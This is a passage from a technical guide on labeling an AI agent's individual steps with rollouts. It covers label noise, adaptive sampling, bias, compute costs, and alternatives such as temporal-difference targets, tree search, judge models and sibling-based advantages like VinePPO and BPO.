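The labeler can correct the value by running eight new rollouts for the chosen action and storing only their result, which averages 0.5 in this example. The choice may still be arbitrary, but the stored value no longer depends on the luck that led to that choice.

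### Training on noisy labels

A reward model can learn from labels that are individually poor. The usual training loss for a predicted probability r and a label y is the cross-entropy:

$$L(r,y)=-\,y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$$

This loss is linear in y. If y is a mean label, which equals p on average, the average loss over many labels is therefore the same as the loss with y = p, and its minimum is at r = p. Noise in the labels slows learning but doesn't change the prediction that minimizes the loss. With an any-success label, the minimum is instead at 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N is 16, the model learns to predict 0.56 for an action with a 5% chance of success, however much data it is trained on.

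For training, it is therefore usually better to label more steps than to label each step more precisely. With 16,000 rollouts, one can label 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts each or 4,000 steps with four each. Both options use the same number of rollouts, so the sampling noise averages out about equally well, and the 4,000 steps show the model more situations. However, each additional step needs its own saved state, neighboring steps of one run resemble each other, and a label from four rollouts is too noisy to check by reading it next to the action.

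Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, argue that the usual loss treats the ratio of successes as if it were the true probability, so that the model may overfit the noise. Their model, BetaPRM, learns from the count of successes instead. It predicts two numbers for each step, a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which together describe a spread of plausible values for p. The standard deviation of that spread is

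$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

This is the standard error from above with κ + 1 in place of N, so we can read κ + 1 as the number of rollouts that would give an estimate as precise as the model's prediction.

Training on the count instead of the ratio would change little by itself. If a model predicts a single probability, the cross-entropy with the ratio k/N equals the negative log-likelihood of k successes in N rollouts, divided by N, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. The two losses therefore have the same minimum when every step has the same N, as in the data Li and colleagues used. The new part is the second output. When N differs between steps, weighting each step's loss by its N matters, because a label from 32 rollouts carries more information than one from six.

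Li and colleagues trained models on steps from solutions to mathematics problems with images, using 16 continuations per step, then used the models to pick one of 16 complete solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 points over the standard loss, depending on the underlying model. Detection of single wrong steps improved or worsened by about a point or less. Only BetaPRM's scores lost points for uncertain steps when choosing solutions, so the gain doesn't come from the loss alone.

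### Spending rollouts where the estimate is uncertain

Running the same number of rollouts, N, from every state wastes compute on states that are clearly won or lost. To reach the same standard error everywhere, N has to be proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success from that state. A state with p = 0.5 therefore needs nearly three times as many rollouts as one with p = 0.1. The labeler can estimate p from the first few rollouts and then decide whether to run more.

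*From Static to Dynamic*, the 2025 work on mathematics that kept the share of successes as a training target, labels steps in this way.

1. The model continues the solution six times from the step.
2. The program sorts the continuations into three groups by their length and by how confident the model was while writing them.
3. It computes half the width of the Wilson interval for each group and combines the three values into one uncertainty for the step.
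4. If the uncertainty is above 0.1, the model writes more continuations, and the program repeats the calculation. It stops when the uncertainty is low enough or when the step has had 32 continuations.

Steps with values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, while steps below 0.2 received 6.9 and steps above 0.8 received 7.1. This is close to the three-to-one ratio the formula suggests. Earlier work in mathematics often used 16 rollouts for every step.

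The grouping affects only the decision to stop. The final label is the average of the groups' success rates, weighted by group size, which equals total successes divided by total rollouts. An agent labeler can therefore leave out the groups and compute one interval from all the rollouts.

The confidence level matters more. The paper gives 95% as an example, but at that level six failures in six rollouts leave an uncertainty of about 0.19, nearly twice the stated limit. An average of seven rollouts for the lowest values is therefore hard to explain unless the intervals were narrower. An interval of one standard error, or about 68% confidence, would fit the reported numbers. The low averages also suggest that the program usually stopped when the first six rollouts agreed.

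Stopping when the first six rollouts agree is risky for actions with a small chance of success. An action with a 20% chance fails all six 26% of the time and gets a label of 0. If the labeler otherwise continues to 20 rollouts, the average label for such an action is about 0.16 instead of 0.20, and an action with an 80% chance gets about 0.84. This pushes the labels toward 0 and 1. On a website, where a careful agent can often repair a mistake, the labeler may need to tell 0 from 0.2, so a larger first batch is safer. The paper's main results compare reward models trained on different data sets, and they don't show how much of the gain comes from the adaptive sampling.

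To compare actions, the labeler can likewise add rollouts in batches and stop when the lower end of the best action's interval is above the upper end of every other action's interval. Li and colleagues use this rule to choose among complete solutions, but they compute the bounds from BetaPRM's predictions instead of rollouts. Combined with new continuations from uncertain steps, the rule cut generated tokens by 17% to 34% compared with always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly. A labeler who checks after every batch should use wider intervals than for a single check, because repeating a 5% test after each of five equal batches gives a false positive about 14% of the time.

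*SAPO* (2026), a training method for small reasoning models, saves more rollouts by first scoring every step with a verifier model. It then uses rollouts to test only the first likely error. This suits long runs, but the method never tests a mistake that the verifier misses. Rolling out a few random steps as well would show how often that happens.

### Errors that more rollouts leave in place

The standard error describes only the variation between rollouts from the same setup. A label can also be wrong in a way that every rollout shares, for instance because the rollout policy is weaker than the agent under study or the outcome check rejects correct results. If this shared error, or bias, is b, the typical total error is

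$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With b = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the total error is 0.20 for 8 rollouts, 0.16 for 16, 0.11 for 100, and still 0.10 for 1,000.

*ProAct* (2026), which trains agents to look ahead in interactive environments, deliberately accepts such a bias. A language model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds per step, which was too slow for rollouts, so the method estimates the value of a state by having a program play random moves. In the number game 2048, the program finishes over 1,000 games in under 3 seconds. The estimate has little noise, but it measures how well random play does from that state. This may still rank positions usefully in 2048. On a ticketing site, random clicks would almost never complete an order, so almost all the labels would be zero.

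*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in mathematics, rollout labels differed substantially from human judgments of the steps, regardless of the number of rollouts. Part of the gap is a difference in definition, because a wrong step can have a high chance of success if the model usually recovers from it. More rollouts estimate that chance more precisely, but they don't show whether the step is correct.

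Rollouts from a state tend to succeed or fail together if they all run on one overloaded server or share the same random allocation of seats. When the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the standard error at p = 0.5 is 0.23 for eight rollouts instead of 0.18, and adding more rollouts can't bring it below 0.16. Spreading the rollouts over different machines and times, with a new seed for each, reduces the correlation.

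Labeling the same steps twice shows how noisy the labels are, but it doesn't reveal a bias that both sets share. The comparisons of small samples with a pool of 32 or 64 rollouts miss such a bias too. To find it, the labeler has to compare the labels with something from outside the rollouts, such as results from a stronger model or a person's reading of some of the runs. The standard error is at most about 0.1 at 25 rollouts per state, so if that comparison suggests a bias of about 0.1, a better rollout policy or a corrected outcome check improves the labels more than further rollouts do.

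## What live rollouts cost and cheaper ways to get labels

Loading a saved state takes a few seconds, so a labeling job spends most of its budget on running the agent again. The amount depends on the length of the seed run. A rollout that starts after action t has about T − t actions left in a run of T actions. With N rollouts after every action except the last, the job takes about

$$N\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)=\frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

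live steps, meaning actions that the model chooses and the environment carries out. For a run of 20 actions and eight rollouts per state, this is 1,520 live steps, against 20 for the seed run. Rollouts from the starting state, which the labeler needs for the first action's advantage, add another 160. Replay, with its 1,520 repeated actions, would bring the total to 3,040, but the model doesn't have to choose the repeated ones.

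The number of live steps grows with the square of the run's length, so a run of 40 actions takes 6,240 and a run of 100 takes 39,600. The formula also treats each rollout as no longer than the rest of the seed run, but rollouts that go wrong often continue until the step limit. If the limit were 30 actions and every rollout reached it, the 20-action run would take twice as many live steps.

### An example budget

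Suppose the agent on the ticketing site starts with 4,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word), and each step adds 2,000, of which the agent writes 300. The model reads its whole context at every step. Step 20 occurs in all 152 rollouts and step 2 in only eight, so most of the live steps come late in the run, when the context is long. The model reads an average of 30,000 tokens per rollout step, compared with 23,000 per step in the seed run. Over all the rollouts, it reads 45.6 million tokens and writes 0.46 million.

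Only 2.8 million of the 45.6 million tokens read in this example are new, because all eight rollouts from a state begin with the same context and each step's context begins with the previous one. Many providers offer prompt caching, which means they store the processed beginning of a context and charge less when a later call starts with the same text. If the labeler starts with the last state and works backward, the first call caches nearly the whole seed run. The remaining rollouts should follow soon, because providers delete cached text after a while.

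Token prices differ between providers and change often, so the budget below uses round, invented prices that a labeler should replace with current ones. New tokens read cost $1 per million, cached tokens $0.10 per million, and tokens written $5 per million. A machine that runs the browser and the site costs $0.20 per hour. A live step takes five seconds, three for the model and two for the website, and restoring a state takes three seconds.

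| Item | Amount | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens read | 45.6 million, or 2.8 million with caching | $45.60 | $2.78 |
| Cached tokens read | 42.8 million | none | $4.28 |
| Tokens written | 0.46 million | $2.28 | $2.28 |
| Machines | 2.2 hours | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Total for one seed run | | $48.33 | $9.79 |

The seed run costs about 12 cents with caching, so labeling it costs roughly 80 times as much. Each of the 19 labels costs about 50 cents, and a job with 1,000 seed runs costs about $9,800. At these prices, caching changes the total far more than the method of restoring states does, since replay would add about 50 minutes of machine time per run, or 17 cents.

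The environment can add substantially to the cost if it charges for each call. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say that search services make up a substantial part of the cost of training agents. If each live step included a half-cent search, the searches would cost $7.60, nearly as much as the model.

Figures from work on reasoning are a poor guide to these costs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) models the cost of a rollout similarly, from its tokens and tool calls, and estimates that a typical rollout on a reasoning task uses 100 to 1,000 tokens and one or two tool calls. By comparison, a ten-step rollout from the middle of the ticketing run writes 3,000 tokens and reads 330,000.

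The rollouts for one seed run take 2.2 hours on a single machine and under two minutes on 152 machines, but each machine needs its own browser and copy of the site. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) limited its search for web agents to one environment at a time because of the overhead of maintaining several.

Waiting for rollouts matters most when the labels feed a training loop. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which rollouts took from about 70% to over 90% of a training step's time. The model can't be updated until the slowest rollouts finish. In a one-off labeling job, a free machine can start on the next seed run, so slow rollouts delay only the end of the job.

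### Learning from whole runs with temporal differences

Xi and colleagues train their reward model on complete runs, without rollouts from intermediate states. Their agent attempts each task 16 times from the start. The reward model scores every action, and the training target for each action is computed from the model's own scores for the steps that follow and the final result.

This is temporal-difference learning. Suppose the reward model gives "Open the Friday booking" a score of 0.4 and the next action in the run 0.7. If the environment always responds in the same way, the chance of success shouldn't rise on average from one step to the next under the same policy, so many such cases would mean that 0.4 is too low. Training moves the earlier score toward the later ones. Over many passes, the known final result influences scores further back in the run.

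Let $M_t$ be the model's current score for action t, R the final result, and λ a number between 0 and 1. Without discounting of later rewards, the target of Xi and colleagues works out to

$$\hat Q_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{k}M_{t+k}+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

This is a weighted average of the model's scores from step t onward and the final result, R. With λ = 1, every step's target is the run's final result. Xi and colleagues used λ = 0.95. They limited WebShop runs to six actions, so the final result has a weight of at least 0.77 in every target. In BabyAI, where the limit is 20 actions, that weight falls to 0.38 for the first action of the longest runs. The WebShop targets are therefore mostly copies of the final result, and the reward model learns useful step scores from them by averaging over 16 attempts at each task.

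Xi and colleagues compared these targets with rollout labels. They counted the tokens the agent had to generate for each data set, then used the resulting reward models in two ways. In "best of 64", the reward model picks one of 64 complete runs. In beam search, the agent proposes eight next actions for each of eight partial runs, and the reward model keeps the best eight.

| Environment | Training target | Tokens generated | Best of 64 | Beam search |
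|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Rollout labels | 1.9× | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | Temporal-difference targets | 1.0× | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | Rollout labels | 2.8× | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| BabyAI | Temporal-difference targets | 1.0× | 94.4 | 89.8 |

The rollout labels took more tokens and produced slightly worse reward models. The test sets contain 100 WebShop tasks and 90 BabyAI tasks, so the gaps amount to one or two tasks, except for a larger gap with beam search on WebShop.

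The comparison also changes several things at once. The rollout labels came from one seed run per task, with 16 rollouts after each action, and the labeler discarded the states that those rollouts passed through. The other reward model trained on 16 separate runs per task, so it saw far more situations. Xi and colleagues also used the any-success label, which, with 16 rollouts, hides most differences between actions. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model for mathematics on mean labels and another on any-success labels. The first judged 70.1% of steps correctly and the second 63.3%. Xi and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether rollout labels are worse in general. A fairer test for agents would use mean labels from a few rollouts per state, spread over many seed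 runs, with the same number of tokens.

Rollouts from every state take more steps than complete runs, and the gap should widen as runs get longer. For runs of T actions, N rollouts from every state take about (T − 1)/2 times as many steps as N complete runs. The reported ratios of 1.9 and 2.8 fit runs of about five actions and six to seven actions, and the ratio for a run of 20 actions would be 9.5. However, in long runs the targets for early steps consist mostly of the reward model's own scores, which are guesses at the beginning of training.

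Temporal-difference learning needs only an environment that can be reset to the start, so it is an option when intermediate states can't be saved. But it doesn't give the labeler a count of successes for a step. If the model scores "Cancel booking" at 0.3, the labeler has no rollouts to read that would show why.

### Searching for the first fatal step

Luo and colleagues developed OmegaPRM, a labeling procedure for mathematics that takes less compute. It uses binary search to look for the first wrong step in a failed solution. On an agent's failed run, it would work as follows.

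1. Run eight rollouts from the state in the middle of the run.
2. If at least one succeeds, success was still possible there, so the fatal action must come later. If all fail, the fatal action is at or before that point.
3. Repeat in the remaining half until the last state with a success and the first state without one are neighbors. The action between them is the fatal one.

If action 17 of 20 is fatal, the search tests the states after actions 10, 15, 17 and 16. This takes 32 rollouts and 176 live steps instead of 1,520. If action 3 is fatal, the search takes 480 live steps, because rollouts from early states are longer. The number of states to test grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

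The method works only if an agent that loses its chance of success never regains it, and if eight rollouts are enough to detect the loss. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume no false positives or negatives, which is a reasonable simplification in mathematics. On a website, though, the chance of success may fall to 5% after a bad click and rise again when the agent happens to empty the cart. If all eight rollouts from the low point fail, the search moves to the earlier half of the run and labels an action there as the mistake. Even when each rollout has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time.

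Even when it works, binary search finds the step where success became impossible, which may come after the step where most of the chance of success was lost. In the booking example, the search would test the states after actions 3, 4 and 5 and correctly find "Confirm cancellation". It would never test the state after action 2, so it would miss the drop from 0.75 to 0.25 at "Cancel booking". It also gives no label to steps after the one that made success impossible. This is enough for finding irreversible mistakes but not for ranking ordinary clicks.

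### Sharing rollouts in a tree

Instead of discarding rollouts after labeling one step, OmegaPRM stores them all and searches the failed ones for their own first errors. To decide which rollout r from which state s to search next, it uses a score that includes the term

$$Q(s,r)=\alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\;\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where MC(s) is the share of successful rollouts from s, len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens, and α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 are constants. The term is largest for short rollouts from states where the model usually succeeds. A failure there probably contains a mistake that the model could have avoided, which makes it a useful training example. Another term favors states that the search has seldom visited.

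With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labeled steps this way, compared with 200,000 from rollouts at every step. Labels from the same tree resemble each other, so the 15 million contain much less than 75 times as much information as the 200,000. They trained a reward model on a random tenth of the 15 million labels, then had their Gemini Pro model answer each of 500 competition problems 64 times. When the reward model weighted the votes, 69.4% of the final answers were correct, compared with 67.2% for both a reward model trained on rollouts at every step and a plain majority vote.

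Ji and colleagues share rollouts for agents in a training method called Tree-GRPO. For each question, the agent first completes a few independent runs. The program then picks random steps in them, and the agent continues from each of these steps to a new ending. A branch from a random step costs on average half as much as a complete run. If a complete run costs B and a tree gets e branches, then

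$$\text{cost}=B\left(1+\frac{e}{2}\right),\qquad \text{finished runs}=1+e$$

With two branches per tree, three finished runs cost as much as two independent ones, which is the factor of about 1.5 that Ji and colleagues report. The factor approaches 2 as the number of branches grows. (Their printed formula for several trees seems to leave the number of trees out of the second term.)

The tree also changes what the model learns from a final result. Tree-GRPO compares each run's result with the average in its own tree and with the average over all trees, then adds the two differences to get the run's advantage. Suppose two runs share their first eight steps, and one succeeds while the other fails. Their advantages within the tree are opposite, so their effects on the shared steps nearly cancel, and training mostly affects the steps after the branch. Ji and colleagues show that, under simplifying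 assumptions, the gradient has the same form as in preference training on pairs of continuations from the same step.

A labeler could build a regular tree instead. If runs last 20 steps and the labeler splits each copy of the agent in two after steps 5, 10 and 15, the tree has eight endings and takes 75 live steps, while eight separate runs take 160. The state after step 5 has eight results below it, each state after step 10 has four, and each state after step 15 has two. But the eight results share steps, so they aren't independent. If the outcome depends mainly on steps 6 to 10, they contain only two independent attempts at those steps, and the standard error is about as large as with two rollouts. All the steps between two branching points also get the same label.

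Ji and colleagues tested their method only on question answering with search tools, where the text of the run is the whole state. When the agent changes its environment, each branch needs a restored copy of that environment, and Dong and colleagues point out that the time to copy a sandbox then limits training speed.

### Stopping rollouts early

Capping each rollout at four actions reduces the live steps for the 20-action run from 1,520 to 560. Most of the capped rollouts stop before the end of the task, so the outcome check can't score them. On the ticketing site, only those that start after action 16 or later could finish within four actions.

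Stopping a rollout early is simple only when the environment gives rewards along the way. *ProAct* defines the value of a state as the average discounted sum of rewards over a limited number of steps. This suits games such as 2048, where the player scores points throughout. Without such rewards, a model has to judge the unfinished run, and the label depends on that judgment.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help in such a case. *MAXS* (2026), a method in which an agent looks a few steps ahead before choosing, had an accuracy of 0.375 on olympiad problems with three steps of lookahead and 0.484 with four. Accuracy fell beyond four steps, while token use rose from 332 million at three steps to 661 million at six. The best length will be different for a website, and a labeler can find it by running a sample of rollouts to the end and checking how well the shortened ones predict the results.

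### Training a model to replace the rollouts

A reward model trained on rollout labels can score new steps without any further live rollouts. In IPR's test, such a model kept some, but not all, of the gain from real rollouts.

Scoring is cheap because the model reads the context once and writes almost nothing. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses a trained value model to decide which partial runs an agent should continue, describes the value model's cost as small compared with that of the agent, which has to read and write at every step. In the example budget, reading the context of one state costs 2 or 3 cents even without caching, compared with about 50 cents for a rollout label. The training data still costs money. If a reward model needs labels from 1,000 seed runs, it saves money only after scoring about 1,000 more runs that would otherwise have needed rollouts.

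The model's errors matter more when a search relies on its scores at every step. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) used the scores of an existing process reward model to guide a search through partial solutions. The search took more compute than picking the best of several complete solutions and brought no significant improvement. The scores were poor estimates of a state's value, became less reliable deeper into a solution, and transferred badly to other kinds of problems. The study covers only 23 problems and one model, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. The drop in reliability with depth is still a concern for long agent runs, so a labeler should keep making rollout labels for a random sample of steps and compare them with the model's scores, separately for early and late steps.

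### Judging actions without executing them

*PRO-CUA* uses no rollouts from intermediate states, even for training the judge. The judge is an existing vision-language model that grades proposed actions from an annotated screenshot. It follows a written instruction to predict what an action would do before deciding whether the action is correct.

Training alternates between two stages. The agent first attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with at most 20 actions each, and the program records the states. For each recorded state, the agent then proposes new actions and learns to favor those that the judge approves. One round takes at most 5,120 live steps. Labeling every recorded action with eight rollouts would take up to 389,000 more.

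The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved after ten rounds, as judged by GPT-5. The agents were built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The fixed-rule method rewards an action only if it matches the action taken in a successful run.

| Training method | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| Imitating successful runs | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
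| Step rewards from fixed rules | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| *PRO-CUA* | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were similar on the first two benchmarks, but the fixed rules did slightly better on Online-Mind2Web (29.9% against 28.8%).

Much of the advantage probably comes from having more data, because the judge can also grade actions in failed runs, where the fixed rules have nothing to compare them with. When the 4-billion-parameter agent trained only on states from successful runs, the judge's lead over the rules on WebVoyager shrank to about two points (36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge, against 34.7%).

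The judge's marks are not probabilities of success. GPT-5 mini approved about half of the actions and a small Qwen model over 70%, yet the agents trained on their marks performed almost equally well. Training compares actions proposed in the same state, so a judge that is too lenient everywhere does little harm. But the marks don't show whether "Cancel booking" lowers the chance of success by 0.1 or by 0.5. The judge is also instructed to reject useless scrolling and any action for which a strictly better one exists. A harmless scroll through the cancellation terms would then count as wrong, although its rollout label shows no change.

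Model judges are very cheap. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels recorded agent runs, gives a cost of 2.98 dollars for judging 3,000 runs with two calls each, or about a tenth of a cent per run. It compares its total of 7.18 dollars, including training, with the higher cost of 200 new WebArena rollouts with GPT-4o, an older model. The training cost in that total looks too low, since the listed 4.4 hours on eight GPUs at 1.05 dollars per GPU-hour come to about 37 dollars. This doesn't affect the judging cost, but that cost covers only judgments of whole runs, and step labels need at least one judgment per action.

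### Predicting what the environment would do

Another way to avoid live steps is to have a model, usually called a world model, predict what the environment would show after an action. The labeler could then run rollouts on these predictions alone, without snapshots, machines or payments. This works only if the predictions are accurate and a judge can use them.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested both conditions for choosing actions on a desktop. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and a judge based on the same model picked one. In one version, the judge saw only the proposals. In another, it also read a model's text prediction of the next one to three states. In the third, it saw real screenshots of those states, which the researchers obtained by saving the virtual machine, carrying out the actions and restoring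 it.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and no further help, the judge solved 43.8% of 360 desktop tasks within 15 actions when it did not look ahead. Showing it real screenshots of the next two states raised this to 48.0%. Text predictions of these two states gave 44.9% with one prediction method and 40.1% with another.

When the agent and the judge also had a tutorial for the task, the judge alone solved 51.7%. Adding real screenshots brought no significant gain, and text predictions lowered the score to between 47.2% and 50.1%. On 169 tasks in scientific software, the same model with a tutorial solved 40.2% without looking ahead, 39.1% to 42.4% with real screenshots, and 33.7% to 37.5% with text predictions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to predictions of things that wouldn't happen.

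Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort the causes of 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real screenshots instead of predicted ones. The most common cause was that the agent and the judge misread whether the task was finished, and the next was that the judge couldn't tell which future showed progress. Better predictions alone would therefore not make such a judge reliable.

The experiment used only Qwen models and measured how well a judge chooses actions from at most three steps of lookahead. It didn't test full rollouts in a predicted environment, where prediction errors would have more steps to build up. A rollout label avoids the judge's main difficulty because the rollout continues to the end and a program checks the result. In a predicted environment, that program would have no real order table to search, so a model would have to decide whether the imagined order exists.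 Judgments of this kind failed most often in the experiment.

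## Choosing where to branch and comparing actions from the same state

A labeler can also save compute by picking a few states of a run and trying several actions from each. Labeling every state of the twenty-step ticketing run takes 1,520 live steps. Sampling four actions at each of the states after steps 5, 10 and 15, with eight rollouts per action, takes 960. The labeler leaves most steps unlabeled but learns how the agent's action compares with the alternatives. Actions taken from the same restored state are called siblings.

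Most work on siblings is about training agents, and it usually uses only one rollout per action. The arithmetic is the same with more rollouts.

### Scoring an action against its siblings

Suppose the rollout policy π samples K actions independently in state s, and each action gets one rollout. Let $G_k$ be the result of sibling k, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The leave-one-out advantage compares each result with the average of the others:

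$$\hat A_k = G_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}G_j$$

On average, $G_k$ equals the action value $Q^\pi(s,a_k)$. The policy chose the other actions independently of $a_k$, so the mean of their results equals the state value $V^\pi(s)$ on average. Subtracting that mean from $G_k$ therefore gives the advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a_k) - V^\pi(s)$, on average. This doesn't require knowing the policy's action probabilities, because sampling from the policy already weights the actions correctly.

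The baseline for each result is the average of the other K − 1 results. Including $G_k$ in its own baseline would multiply every advantage by (K − 1)/K.

Suppose four sibling rollouts start from the concert page and two of them succeed. The true advantages on that page were +0.25 for "Choose on seat map" and −0.375 for "Best available".

| Sibling | Action | Result | Average of the other three | Advantage |
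|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose on seat map | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 2 | Choose on seat map | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 3 | Choose on seat map | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | Best available | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

The third sibling took the better action but had bad luck and got the same score as the worse action. The typical error of a single advantage here is about 0.5, which is too large for these numbers to serve as labels. The errors average out over thousands of states, so the advantages can still be used to train a model. If three siblings had succeeded, the successes would get +1/3 and the failure −1. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero, and the rollouts would not show which action is better.

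Siblings that repeat the same action must stay in the group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, a training method for coding agents, use a different comparison. They restore a state from a finished run, sample one alternative that must differ from the action taken, and subtract the alternative's result from the run's result. This estimates the gap between the action and the alternatives, which is larger than the advantage. If the alternatives appear in the policy's own proportions, then

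$$A^\pi(s,a)=\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\times\text{gap}$$

On the concert page, the gap is +0.625 for "Choose on seat map" and −0.625 for "Best available". Multiplying these gaps by 0.4 and 0.6, respectively, gives back +0.25 and −0.375. Either measure ranks the two buttons correctly, but a data set shouldn't mix them.

### Why a shared prefix reduces the noise

Agents are usually trained from final results with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts a task several times from the start, and every step of a run gets the same score, which is the run's result minus the average for that group of runs, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore compares an action at step 12 with runs that may have gone wrong at step 3.

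The law of total variance shows how much noise this adds. Let $s_0$ be the start of the task and $s_t$ the state after the first t steps, which are the prefix. The variance of the final result G splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s_0)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s_t)\big]}_{\sigma^2}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(V^\pi(s_t)\big)}_{\nu^2}$$

The first part, σ², is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has reached $s_t$. The second, ν², comes from the prefix, because some prefixes lead to better states than others.

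A leave-one-out advantage subtracts the average of K − 1 independent results from another one. If each has variance v, the difference has variance v + v/(K − 1), which equals vK/(K − 1). For whole runs, v is σ² + ν². Siblings all start from the same $s_t$, so within a group the prefix can't vary and only σ² remains. Their average advantage is also zero in every state, so pooling groups from different states adds no further variance. The reduction is therefore

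$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{whole runs}})-\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{siblings}})=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\nu^2$$

For example, suppose the agent searches for the right date in half of its runs and succeeds with probability 0.9, and searches for the wrong date in the other half and succeeds with probability 0.1. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, of which the choice of date accounts for 0.16. With K = 4, an advantage estimated from whole runs has a variance of 0.33, and one estimated from siblings has a variance of 0.12.

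This is He and colleagues' main theorem for Branching Policy Optimization. It compares individual advantage estimates, but K siblings give estimates for only one state, whereas K whole runs give some credit to every step of every run. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that siblings are a better use of a given number of rollouts.

Small sibling groups can also lose the advantage of lower variance. Two siblings give a variance of 2σ², while a leave-one-out group of eight whole runs gives (8/7)(σ² + ν²), so the pair has lower variance only if ν² is more than three quarters of σ². Li and colleagues, who use pairs, therefore claim lower variance only under a condition on the data.

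Runs branched from the same state share it only until they take different actions. *Look Back* (2026), on reinforcement learning with learned models of the environment, analyzes methods that keep using the same branches as the baseline for later steps. The baseline then adds variance but no bias.

Siblings can also share the environment's random choices. If "Best available" assigns the same seats in every copy, luck in the seat assignment affects all siblings alike. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves for whole runs that sharing randomness leaves the leave-one-out gradient unbiased. For labeling, each rollout of an action still needs a different seed, but a labeler who runs eight rollouts per action can use the same eight seeds for every action.

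### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues instead reduce the same noise by estimating state values. PPO, an older training method, uses a second network to predict the value of each state. They found that on mathematics problems these predictions were poor and barely better than chance at comparing alternative steps.

VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts. From each state in a training run, the current model generates K extra continuations, and the share that reaches the right answer is the estimate of V. The advantage of a step is the change in mean label described earlier, computed during training. The resulting gradient is unbiased even with K = 1.

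VinePPO outperformed PPO and GRPO when training two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. Its extra rollouts made each update slower, but it reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. All methods used the same 64 training runs per question, and VinePPO used its value rollouts in addition to these.

VinePPO scores only the actions in the run and does not train on the extra continuations. Sibling methods also score alternative actions and can train on them. But VinePPO's scores are less noisy. With four rollouts per state and values near 0.5, its advantage has a typical error of 0.35, compared with 0.58 for one of four siblings.

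### Branching Policy Optimization

He and colleagues brought sibling comparison to agents in sandboxes in July 2026. For each task, their method, BPO, does the following.

1. The agent attempts the task once from start to finish. This run is the backbone.
2. The program measures the policy's entropy before each action, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero if the model is certain.
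3. It picks the M steps with the highest entropy, at least 64 tokens apart.
4. It restores the state before each of these steps K − 1 times. The agent samples a new action each time and continues to the end.
5. It computes the leave-one-out advantages, with the backbone's action as one of the K siblings, and updates the model.

This produces 1 + M(K − 1) final results per task, or 13 with four branch points and four siblings each. The table shows the share of test tasks solved, averaged over three training runs, for every benchmark except WebShop, which gives partial credit that the paper rescales to a percentage.

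| Training method (Qwen2.5-7B) | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (whole runs) | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 |
| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| BPO | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 |

With Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, the scores were 60.4, 61.0 and 65.2. The gains over GRPO are 4.8 to 5.9 points, and the standard deviations between training runs are about 1 to 2 points. The paper's abstract gives gains of 3.6 to 6.1 points over GRPO and RLOO, a similar method, but the gains calculated from its results are 4.8 to 8.1 points. The variance of the gradient's size was about half of GRPO's, in line with the theorem.

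He and colleagues say that they matched the number of final results per task, but GRPO had eight and VinePPO had eight plus eight value rollouts. For BPO, the paper describes either 13 results that they "sub-sample to match" or a setting with seven. BPO's WebShop score of 67.8 also appears in a later test with four siblings and four branch points, the setting with 13 results. The unbranched control in that test is a fairer comparison because it also had 13 results. It scored 62.4, which is 5.4 points below BPO, so the extra results explain little of BPO's lead.

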